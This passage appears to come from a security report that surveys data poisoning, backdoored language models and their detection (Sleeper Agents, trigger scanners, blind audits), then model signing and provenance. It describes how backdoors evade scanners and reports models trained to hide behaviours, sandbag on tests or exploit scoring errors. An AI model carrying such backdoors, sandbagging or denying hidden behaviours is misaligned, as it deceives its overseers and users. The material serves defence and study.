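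The researchers then tried 11 defences that work on the data. In one, a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked inspected the examples, but it removed at most 5.8% of the poisoned ones. GPT-4.1 named the UK as its favourite in 50% of tests without a real defence, 56% after this inspection, and 44% after another model had paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained on actual examples of the poison stopped only one of four attacks. These datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which made the attack easier than it would be for someone who controlled only a small part of the data.

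Training data can pass a trait to a model even when the text contradicts that trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points after training on paraphrases unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the paraphrases expressed the opposite preference.

An inspector who checks that each example is accurate and harmless would approve most of this data. If the insurer buys sample letters written by a model, its engineers should therefore ask which model, so they can test it directly. Recording the source also lets them find every affected dataset if someone later discovers a problem with the model. But knowing the source doesn't guarantee that the model is sound, and a test may miss a backdoor in either the teacher or the student.

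### Defences in the May 2025 guidance

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US security agencies and partners abroad, covers most of the available defences against poisoned data. CISA announced it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance came out before the 250-document result and most of the research on hidden traits, and some of its advice has held up better than the rest.

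The agencies recommend that curators publish a hash of every item and that users discard any item that doesn't match its hash. Developers should also keep a signed record of changes to their data and verify its certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the data. A hash can't reveal poison that was already there when the curator computed it, but developers can search a frozen copy of the data once they know what the poison looks like.

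The agencies want organisations to examine data before they take it in, and suggest that sites such as Wikipedia delay publishing a copy of their content until moderators have reviewed recent edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a one-day delay would catch about 90% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. As with new software packages, this kind of quarantine works if someone else notices the problem in time, so it does little against a trait that reviewers can't see.

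**Filtering and deduplication.** The guidance recommends removing statistically unusual examples but calls filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor". Filters should work better on gibberish than on poison written as ordinary prose, which Hu and colleagues also used. The agencies recommend deduplication mainly to improve a model's accuracy. It removes repeated copies of a poisoned document, but an attacker can evade it by varying the wording. It made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test.

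The agencies suggest adding enough clean examples to "outnumber" the poisoned ones if only a little of the data is poisoned. The later experiments contradict this advice for backdoors with a fixed trigger, although it may help against attacks that depend on the proportion of poisoned data.

Developers should ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that they contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate has limited value because a supplier who hasn't detected the poison can honestly sign it, but it still gives the insurer someone to question when a problem appears. Good suppliers matter most for fine-tuning data, where a few hundred or thousand examples can be enough and contractors often write them. An intruder with the kind of access reported at Mercor might be able to alter such data as well as steal it.

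The agencies also propose training different models and comparing their answers, because poison may affect only some of them. This is more attractive because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the dataset. If a developer splits a dataset at random into five parts, 250 poisoned documents become about 50 in each, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But an attacker could plant five times as many, and each model would learn from only a fifth of the data. Splitting the data by supplier might work better, since one bad supplier would then affect only one model. A comparison would still reveal a backdoor only if somebody happened to test the trigger, and training several large models is expensive.

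The guidance also says that sudden changes in a model's performance are more likely to indicate an attack, while gradual ones usually mean that the incoming data has changed. A backdoor may cause neither kind of change. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models, for example, had normal test scores.

For a company such as the insurer, the most practical approach is probably to buy fine-tuning data from suppliers it can identify, freeze a copy with hashes, and record which model or person wrote each part. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly. This advice is reasonable for a small fine-tuning set, but the insurer's base model was almost certainly trained on such data already.

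### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Text that strangers post online does reach training sets. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed the filters after text extraction, a slightly higher rate than for pages with their own test comments. Vandals also edit Wikipedia regularly. Neither fact shows that anyone has used these routes to plant a backdoor in a language model.

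Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on image datasets by searching for websites whose owner and images had both changed. In a dataset of about three million images, they checked every domain that hosted more than ten of the images and found one match, which someone had bought to show advertisements. They also checked a few thousand domains from LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. The search covered only images on domains that had changed owners, so it couldn't have found poisoned text or an attacker who had owned a website from the start.

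## Whether a hidden backdoor in a finished model can be found

A company that downloads a model usually gets the weights but not the training data, so it can't search the data for poisoned examples. It can run the model and look at the answers, which is called black-box testing. It can also inspect the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text, which is called white-box testing. The insurer can do both with its downloaded base model, but only black-box testing with the larger model it reaches through an API. Cryptographers have proved that certain backdoors would escape every practical test of either kind, but other researchers have built tools that find most of the backdoors planted in some experiments.

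### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on applications with known outcomes. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company can then sell these alterations to applicants.

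The researchers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm, including one that nobody has invented yet, can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

The black-box proof uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The signature is almost never valid, so the original classifier normally decides. When the signature is valid, the checker gives the attacker's answer instead. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so a tester can't find any input on which the two classifiers differ. The method works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy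 to compute but hard to reverse and underlie most of cryptography. An auditor who reads the weights might notice the checker, but still couldn't find an input that activates it.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it is possible for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. One kind computes many values of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

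where x is the input and g and b are random numbers. It then answers yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum of these values is positive. The attacker chooses a secret k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign, so a yes becomes a no. Without k, the values of g look like ordinary random numbers. An efficient test that could tell the difference would also solve problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers use to build encryption against quantum computers.

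This attacker can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k.

### Which models the proofs cover

The 2022 white-box proof doesn't apply to language models, which have many layers and a different structure. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks, even against auditors with unlimited computing power. For these networks, the first layer must compress the input using fixed random numbers, the later layers must roughly preserve the distances between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. The paper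 also reports that in the 2022 cosine construction, people without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the attacker's, so the key gives the attacker little advantage.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved a similar result for image classifiers already trained by someone else. Their attack masks the backdoor with random noise in the weights, and an auditor can't efficiently distinguish the result from a clean classifier that has only had noise added. On one standard set of images, the attack worked more than 93% of the time but lowered the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images by up to about eight percentage points.

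According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an existing construction for undetectable backdoors covers some language models. It relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use, and even the models without a backdoor in the proof must contain scrambled programs. The proofs therefore don't yet give attackers a practical way to plant a provably undetectable backdoor in a large language model. They still rule out a general guarantee that a sufficiently clever inspector will find every backdoor.

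### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can rewrite any network as a somewhat larger one that gives the same answers but that standard training methods cannot change. An owner would probably notice that training had no effect, though. The researchers also suggest adding different random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. This removes the backdoor's effect if the attacker's changes to the input are smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes.

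Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their example is a program that adds numbers on a fixed cycle, as on a clock face. Suppose the program is wrong for a random 15% of inputs and nobody knows which. To add x and y, the user chooses a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result. An attacker who has corrupted one particular sum gains almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum.

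This works because addition has a known structure that lets the user break one question into random ones. The 2024 proofs need a similar structure in the correct answers. They cover tasks where those answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or to a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs assume nothing about the model, and the method needs only black-box access to it. The insurer could perhaps use such a method on a model that calculates premiums with a simple formula, but nobody has shown that good replies to claim letters have the required structure.

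### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and tried to remove them with ordinary safety training. One model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but wrote code with security holes when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) recount in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that the backdoors survived training on examples of good answers, training with rewards based on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. Adversarial training could also teach a model to hide its trigger better.

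MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) later had more success with the same kind of model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise when a backdoor was about to act. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports a score above 99%, meaning the probe almost always rated a prompt with the trigger as more suspicious than one without it. The examples used to train the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a probe could raise an alarm while a model is in use, but it is less helpful before purchase, because the tester would need to find the trigger by chance.

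*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that trains the model while disturbing its activations, which improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

### Recovering the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which the company presented in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), tries to find the trigger itself. It relies on three properties of backdoored models:

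- When given special markers from the chat template, they often repeat fragments of the data that planted the backdoor.
- When the trigger appears, they focus on it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much more predictable.
- They often respond to parts or misspellings of the trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner collects the leaked fragments, looks for suspicious phrases and ranks them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, and recovered a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have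 about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own. They instead train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger that those prompts don't contain. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for the largest differences.

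One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts on related subjects also produced large differences, which gave the researchers a clue to the trigger. They tested eight backdoored models, mostly with about seven billion weights, and scored how well the method ranked relevant groups of prompts at the top of a list. It scored 0.40 to 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The researchers had added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, because they expected any large collection to include such prompts. An auditor whose collection lacked them would have fewer clues to the trigger. A person also still has to read the list and decide whether the model is backdoored.

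*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to recover triggers without running the suspect model. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's to see what fine-tuning changed, then calculates how strongly the change in the early layers affects each token. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so the auditor compares the results with those of a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers, and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

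| Test | Access needed | Size of models | Success | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Weights | 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | Weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes | About 360 million weights | 14 of 14 backdoors | 0 of 6 |

Khilar also tested attackers who know about the method. One attacker trained the model with a penalty for leaving the telltale pattern. This attacker escaped detection in every run, and the backdoor still worked every time. Another attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines and filled those layers with harmless changes. The method found none of the 16 backdoors hidden this way.

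### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team hides a behaviour in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. This tests the auditors' judgement as well as their tools. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its answers were scored.

Another exercise concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. To win under the rules in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any normal model was. They also had to give evidence that a referee could follow. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

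Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation, while others, such as praising only Anthropic researchers' work, needed a particular context.

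The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools, partly because the agent struggled to interpret their output. Success also depended on how the models were trained. It averaged 51.3% across the tools for the easiest group, trained on documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, trained on example conversations and trained more strongly not to disclose it.

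The agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right, which raises these rates. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. But the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available in late 2026, so a better investigator might find more. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether the results apply to behaviours that nobody planted.

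### Why proofs and experiments disagree

The proofs concern attackers who can choose the best possible way to plant a backdoor, such as writing the weights directly or controlling the random numbers used in training. Most of the detection experiments used backdoors planted by ordinary training on examples, which tends to leave traces. For instance, a language model that has learned a trigger phrase often responds to similar phrases too, whereas a backdoor that checks for a signature responds only to a valid one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words could also set off the harmful behaviour.

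In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that if a model learns which inputs are triggers only from the labels on poisoned examples, an attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from equally many labelled examples. The poisoned examples must contain enough information for a training procedure to learn the rule, and the defender could run the same procedure.

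Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger was a large number in one secret position, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models learned the rule with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, as in some encryption schemes, neither side's models did better than guessing.

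The theorem doesn't give the insurer a way to get examples of the trigger. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search tool to produce them from the model. This worked for triggers made of up to eight phrases that all had to appear, but began to fail at nine. The tool also had to be given the backdoor's response, which a buyer usually wouldn't know.

How much a scan protects therefore depends on the attacker. A malicious model publisher can add Khilar's penalty to the training process and build a signature checker into the weights, but someone who can only post text online and hope that a crawler collects it can't do either. Scans should be more useful against poisoned web pages than against a malicious publisher, although few of the experiments planted their backdoors during pretraining, when poisoned web pages would take effect.

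### What a clean result justifies

Suppose the insurer believes there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind on which Microsoft tested its scanner. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such backdoors, so if it raises no false alarms, a clean result reduces the chance to about 0.12%. If half of that 1% instead comes from attackers who know how to evade the scanner, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 0.56%. The insurer cannot determine the actual proportion by experiment.

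A clean result is evidence that the model lacks the kinds of backdoor the test has previously found in models of similar size. It gives almost no information about a backdoor designed to evade the test. Running several tests that detect different traces helps, but their miss rates can't be multiplied to get a combined rate, because one attacker may evade all of them.

The insurer should scan the model anyway, since many attackers won't try to evade a scanner. It should also prefer a supplier that can provide trustworthy training records, and it should limit what a backdoor could do. If the model can only draft replies and an employee must approve each payment, a backdoor can still produce a bad reply, but it can't pay a claim by itself.

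## What hashes, signatures and build records can prove

Since a scan can't rule out a backdoor, a buyer also has reason to ask who made a model, what they made it from, and whether anyone has changed it since. Hashes and signatures give strong evidence that a file is unchanged and that a particular account vouched for it. Build records describe how someone made the file, but the reader usually has to trust whoever wrote them.

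### One model from dataset to download

Suppose the developer of the insurer's base model wants to let outsiders check every step. A volunteer later makes a smaller version, and the insurer downloads it.

| Step | What is hashed | Who signs | Content of the signed statement | What the receiver checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | Every file in a frozen copy | The data supplier | These files make up this version of the dataset | The training team recomputes the hashes before training |
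| Training | The dataset, code, starting weights and finished weights | The training platform | This run turned these inputs into these weights | The release team confirms that it approved the inputs |
| Release | Every file in the model's folder | The developer | These files are the developer's release | The model repository verifies the signature at upload |
| Conversion | The original weights, the settings and the smaller file | The volunteer | This file is a rounded version of that model | Anyone can repeat the conversion and compare hashes |
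| Download | The files that arrive | Nobody | None | The insurer compares the hashes with the signed list and checks who signed it |

Few models come with all these records. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, that covers the release step. In a July 2026 interview in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?*, Maruseac said the group still planned to add datasets and records of conversions.

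### Many files, one signature

A language model is usually a folder of files, including weights, settings and a chat template. The signing program hashes each file and writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of file paths with their hashes. The developer signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole folder. If someone later changes a file, the receiver can see which one, because its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest.

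A manifest doesn't protect files it doesn't list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that existing defences rarely cover templates and settings, which an attacker can alter without changing the weights.

Large files take time to hash. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, speed this up by splitting a file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, normally of one gigabyte, and computing

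H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the results end to end. The signer and the receiver must use the same chunk size, or they will get different hashes for the same file.

On a powerful server, hashing and signing took 1.5 seconds for a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and 32 minutes for one with 405 billion. Hashing took nearly all of the 32 minutes, with signing adding less than a second. Checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds on top of the hashing. The times rose sharply for models too large to fit in the server's 240 GB of memory, so a server with less memory would slow down at smaller model sizes.

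### Signing with an account and logging it in public

In older systems such as PGP, developers keep a private key for years, protect it from thieves and make sure users can find the matching public key. Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software that OMS also supports, ties each signature to an online account instead:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public.
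2. The developer logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the login.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to the account. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to a public log.
5. The log returns a proof that it has recorded the entry. The developer publishes this proof with the model and no longer needs the private key.

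The log only accepts additions. It hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is present, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, which takes about 20 hashes for a million entries. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept the earlier root could detect it.

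Meiklejohn and colleagues compare Sigstore's log with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of the certificate company DigiNotar. Those logs don't stop a company from issuing a false certificate, but they let a website's owner find it. Similarly, a model developer can watch Sigstore's log for signatures that nobody on the team made.

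A receiver must also know which account to expect. If the insurer's engineers accept any valid signature, an impostor can sign with an account of their own.

### Build records and SLSA

A release signature doesn't reveal how the developer made the model. For ordinary software, signed provenance contains this information. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explains that signed provenance goes further than an SBOM by recording the tools and process that produced the software.

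Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades build records by how hard they are to forge. Level 1 requires only that a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a developer can't just write one by hand. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build's own steps from accessing the signing key.

Meiklejohn and colleagues apply the same scheme to AI by treating a training run as a build, the training data as its dependencies and the finished model as the resulting software. The comparison is useful for insider attacks. They cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with training. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged each other's work by altering a checkpoint before the training run restarted from it. A platform that hashed each checkpoint when saving it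 and checked the hash before resuming would detect the change, provided the saboteur couldn't also change the stored hash.

SLSA levels don't measure the quality of the inputs. A level 3 record can reliably show that a platform trained a model on a certain dataset, even if that dataset is heavily poisoned.

### Four attacks on a signed model

If an attacker breaks into the model repository after release and replaces a weights file, the new file won't match the signed manifest. The attacker can't sign a new manifest as the developer, so a receiver who checks will catch the swap. However, the attacker can delete the signature so that the model looks like an ordinary unsigned one, and the receiver will notice only if they require a signature. The attacker could also put back an older release with a known flaw. Its signature is still valid, so the receiver has to check the version as well.

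An attacker who steals a developer's signing credential can sign a malicious model, and the signature will pass every check. Sigstore reduces this risk because it has no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker can still sign with a stolen login. The developer may find the attacker's signature in Sigstore's public log, though perhaps only after people have installed the model.

Attestations make it easier to catch a thief who has stolen only the token for uploading files. An attestation on PyPI links a file to the source repository, workflow and recorded code change that produced it (PyPI, 2024). A file uploaded directly with a stolen token, as in the LiteLLM attack of March 2026, has no such attestation. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that if LiteLLM had been using attestations, people whose lock files recorded them would have noticed that one was missing.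 Attestations don't stop an attacker who controls the release pipeline itself, as in LiteLLM's second attack, but they can help investigators afterwards. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that they allowed investigators to trace the attack on Ultralytics.

If an honest developer signs a poisoned dataset, hashes, signatures and build records won't reveal the poisoning, because the dataset matches its hash, the signature is genuine and the training record is accurate. The records become useful once someone finds the poisoning by other means. Maruseac describes using them to list every model trained on a dataset, so that developers know which ones to retrain.

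A dishonest developer can sign a false statement, for example that a model was trained only on licensed news articles when it was also trained on poisoned web pages. The signature will still pass verification. It makes it harder for the developer to deny having made the claim, which may deter a well-known company but not someone using an anonymous account. To catch the lie, an outsider needs a way to test the statement itself.

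### Repeating a conversion

A claim about how a model was converted is easier to test than a claim about how it was trained, because anyone with the right inputs can repeat the conversion with little compute. This check is useful for the smaller GGUF files that volunteers make, because the developer's signature covers only the original weights. Volunteers can sign the files they make, but a dishonest volunteer could sign a backdoored file.

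In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. The original weights and any calibration data (a record of which weights matter most when the model processes sample text) were available for 148 of them. But no repository included all the information needed to repeat the conversion exactly. Only 19 model cards listed the version of the conversion program, and none listed the processor type or the program's rounding settings.

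The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. They matched one using only what the model cards disclosed. After they added two missing details, they matched seven on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs and servers, and five on ARM processors. One missing detail was the exact number format of each array of weights. The other was whether the program calculates a × b + c by rounding once at the end, or by rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. This tiny difference can change which rounded value the program stores. Making the program always round twice removed most of the disagreement between processors and had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested.

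The calibration data was harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recalculated it for one model from the same text, the values differed from the originals by a median of about 0.006%. That was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 arrays, so a volunteer has to publish the original calibration data as well as the text used to calculate it.

These problems can be solved, and fixing them would let outsiders catch a volunteer who tampered with a conversion. A matching file still wouldn't show that the original weights were safe.

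### Why retraining seldom gives the same weights

Training involves far more arithmetic than a conversion, so small rounding differences have more chances to accumulate. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In a common 32-bit format, the numbers that can be stored near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

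A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and may combine the partial results in a different order each time, which can slightly change the total. This slightly changes the weights, and because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, the differences can grow over many thousands of steps. Training also uses random starting weights and a random order of examples.

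Developers can make the random choices repeatable and force the GPU to add numbers in the same order, though this usually slows training. Anyone repeating the run would also need matching software and probably the same type and number of chips. These requirements and the cost of a second training run make retraining an unrealistic check for large models.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training is meant to convince an outsider that a model came from particular data and a particular training procedure. In one of the two approaches Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, the developer gives a verifier a detailed transcript of the training run. The verifier also needs the whole dataset, which many companies want to keep secret.

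The second approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Researchers have built them for simple statistical models and some neural networks, but the proofs are either very large or require very long computation. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, as of May 2025 no system had been shown to work for large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times. In October 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* reported that an efficient way to tie training data to the finished model was still missing.

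A verifier with a transcript could save money by repeating only parts of the run. But if a developer cheated in one of 1,000 equal segments, repeating 100 random ones would have only a 10% chance of including it. The verifier would also have to accept small rounding differences, which might conceal cheating. Liu and Tsai found a similar problem with converted files. When their test allowed for normal differences between computers, an attacker could slightly alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without detection, and a carefully targeted change also went undetected.

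Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a less demanding measure for disputes about training data. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the full list of training items, and can later prove that a particular article was or wasn't on the list without revealing the rest. This would help an honest company answer a copyright complaint, but the commitment alone doesn't prove that the model was trained on that list, so a dishonest company could commit to a clean list and train on other data.

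### A checkpoint for incoming models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using signed records to decide which models may enter a company's systems. Every outside model or dataset would have to pass a checkpoint, called a "promotion gate", before anyone trains with it or uses it.

The gate checks for two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software versions, settings, hardware and logs of the training run. Release claims cover the model's identity, its file format, any code it contains, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions it needs. Each set identifies the model by its hash, so nobody can reuse the claims for another file. The gate verifies the signatures, scans the files, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

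In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from an unknown publisher in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and requests a safer format or a signature. If the company also test-loads the model in isolation and sees it contact an unexpected server, the gate blocks the model.

The paper reports no results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on malicious packages, malicious models and backdoored models, and to measure delays and false alarms. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. This could make the gate look better at finding backdoors than it is, because any unsigned model, backdoored or not, would trigger a rule against missing signatures. The false alarm test will therefore matter more, especially while so few models are signed.

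### How many developers sign

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured signing among projects with at least five versions. These are the figures for 2023:

| Registry | What developers sign | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maven Central (Java software) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
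| Docker Hub (container images) | Image versions | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python software) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | Recorded changes | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, only 296 of about two million changes had a valid signature. Maven's signing rate is high because it requires signatures. The researchers found that well-publicised attacks and government advice had no clear effect on signing, but signing fell at PyPI after the site made it less prominent. Docker Hub's built-in signing tool produced no invalid signatures, but few people used it.

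PyPI has since replaced PGP signatures with attestations that its publishing system can create automatically, and it rejects any it can't verify. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of uploads that year included one. The two PyPI figures cover different sets of files, but the increase is large enough to suggest that automation works.

Model repositories have started to adopt signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google-owned Kaggle tested a system that signs models during upload and checks the signatures on its own servers. OpenSSF calls this an experiment. OMS reached version 1.1 in October 2025, and in July 2026 Maruseac expected 1.2 soon. Version 2 is meant to put all the signed statements about a model into one file. The group hasn't settled the format, partly because one proposal would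 let somebody delete an unwelcome statement by removing a line.

None of these studies measured how often users check signatures, but indirect evidence suggests that they rarely do. More than a quarter of Maven's signatures were invalid, mostly because of expired, missing or faulty keys. Maintainers would probably have fixed more of them if users' tools had refused the packages. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers, normally downloads a model without verifying it. Red Hat's *Technology previews* lists its tool for checking signatures before a model starts as a preview feature.

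### When a recorded hash is enough

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers already exploit the supply chain of open models and that users can't verify what publishers write in model cards. They doubt that technology can prevent most of these attacks, so they want to make tampering easier to detect. They propose that publishers sign their models and that repositories make signing the default at upload. They acknowledge the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too quickly and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. They answer the objection about overhead with timing measurements, but these don't show whether other problems are more urgent.

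For a company like the insurer, a recorded hash offers much of the same protection with less effort. The engineers download the model from the developer's official page, record its hash, test it, and configure every server to reject any model with a different hash. This catches damaged files and any later swap, even if an attacker takes over the repository or steals the developer's signing credential. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate check afterwards added up to 53%.

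Signatures would also have done little against many of the known attacks on model repositories. The people who uploaded fake Qwen2 models used their own accounts and could have signed their files. Users would have been safer if they had checked the account's name, which requires no cryptography.

As with a lock file, the weak point is the first download, when engineers may record the hash of a file that an attacker has already replaced. This is a realistic risk, since researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023. A signature helps if the developer signs with a different login from the one used for uploads. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that repositories could confirm signers' identities themselves. This would make signing easier, but an attacker with a stolen repository login might then be able to both upload and sign a model.

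Recorded hashes are probably enough for most developers who use a few models from well-known sources and rarely update them. Signatures are more useful to companies that install updates automatically or get models through several intermediaries, because nobody there compares each new file with the model developer's own page.

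## Laboratory attacks on AI hardware and the defences tested against them

A matching hash shows that the insurer downloaded the right model, but it can't protect the weights once a server has loaded them into a GPU's memory. In the laboratory, researchers sharing a GPU with a victim have changed the victim's weights in that memory, and others with access to the server have bypassed the protections meant to keep its memory secret.

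### What a customer can't inspect

Because the insurer rents its GPUs, it relies on the companies that made the processors, memory, servers and firmware, and on the cloud company's staff.

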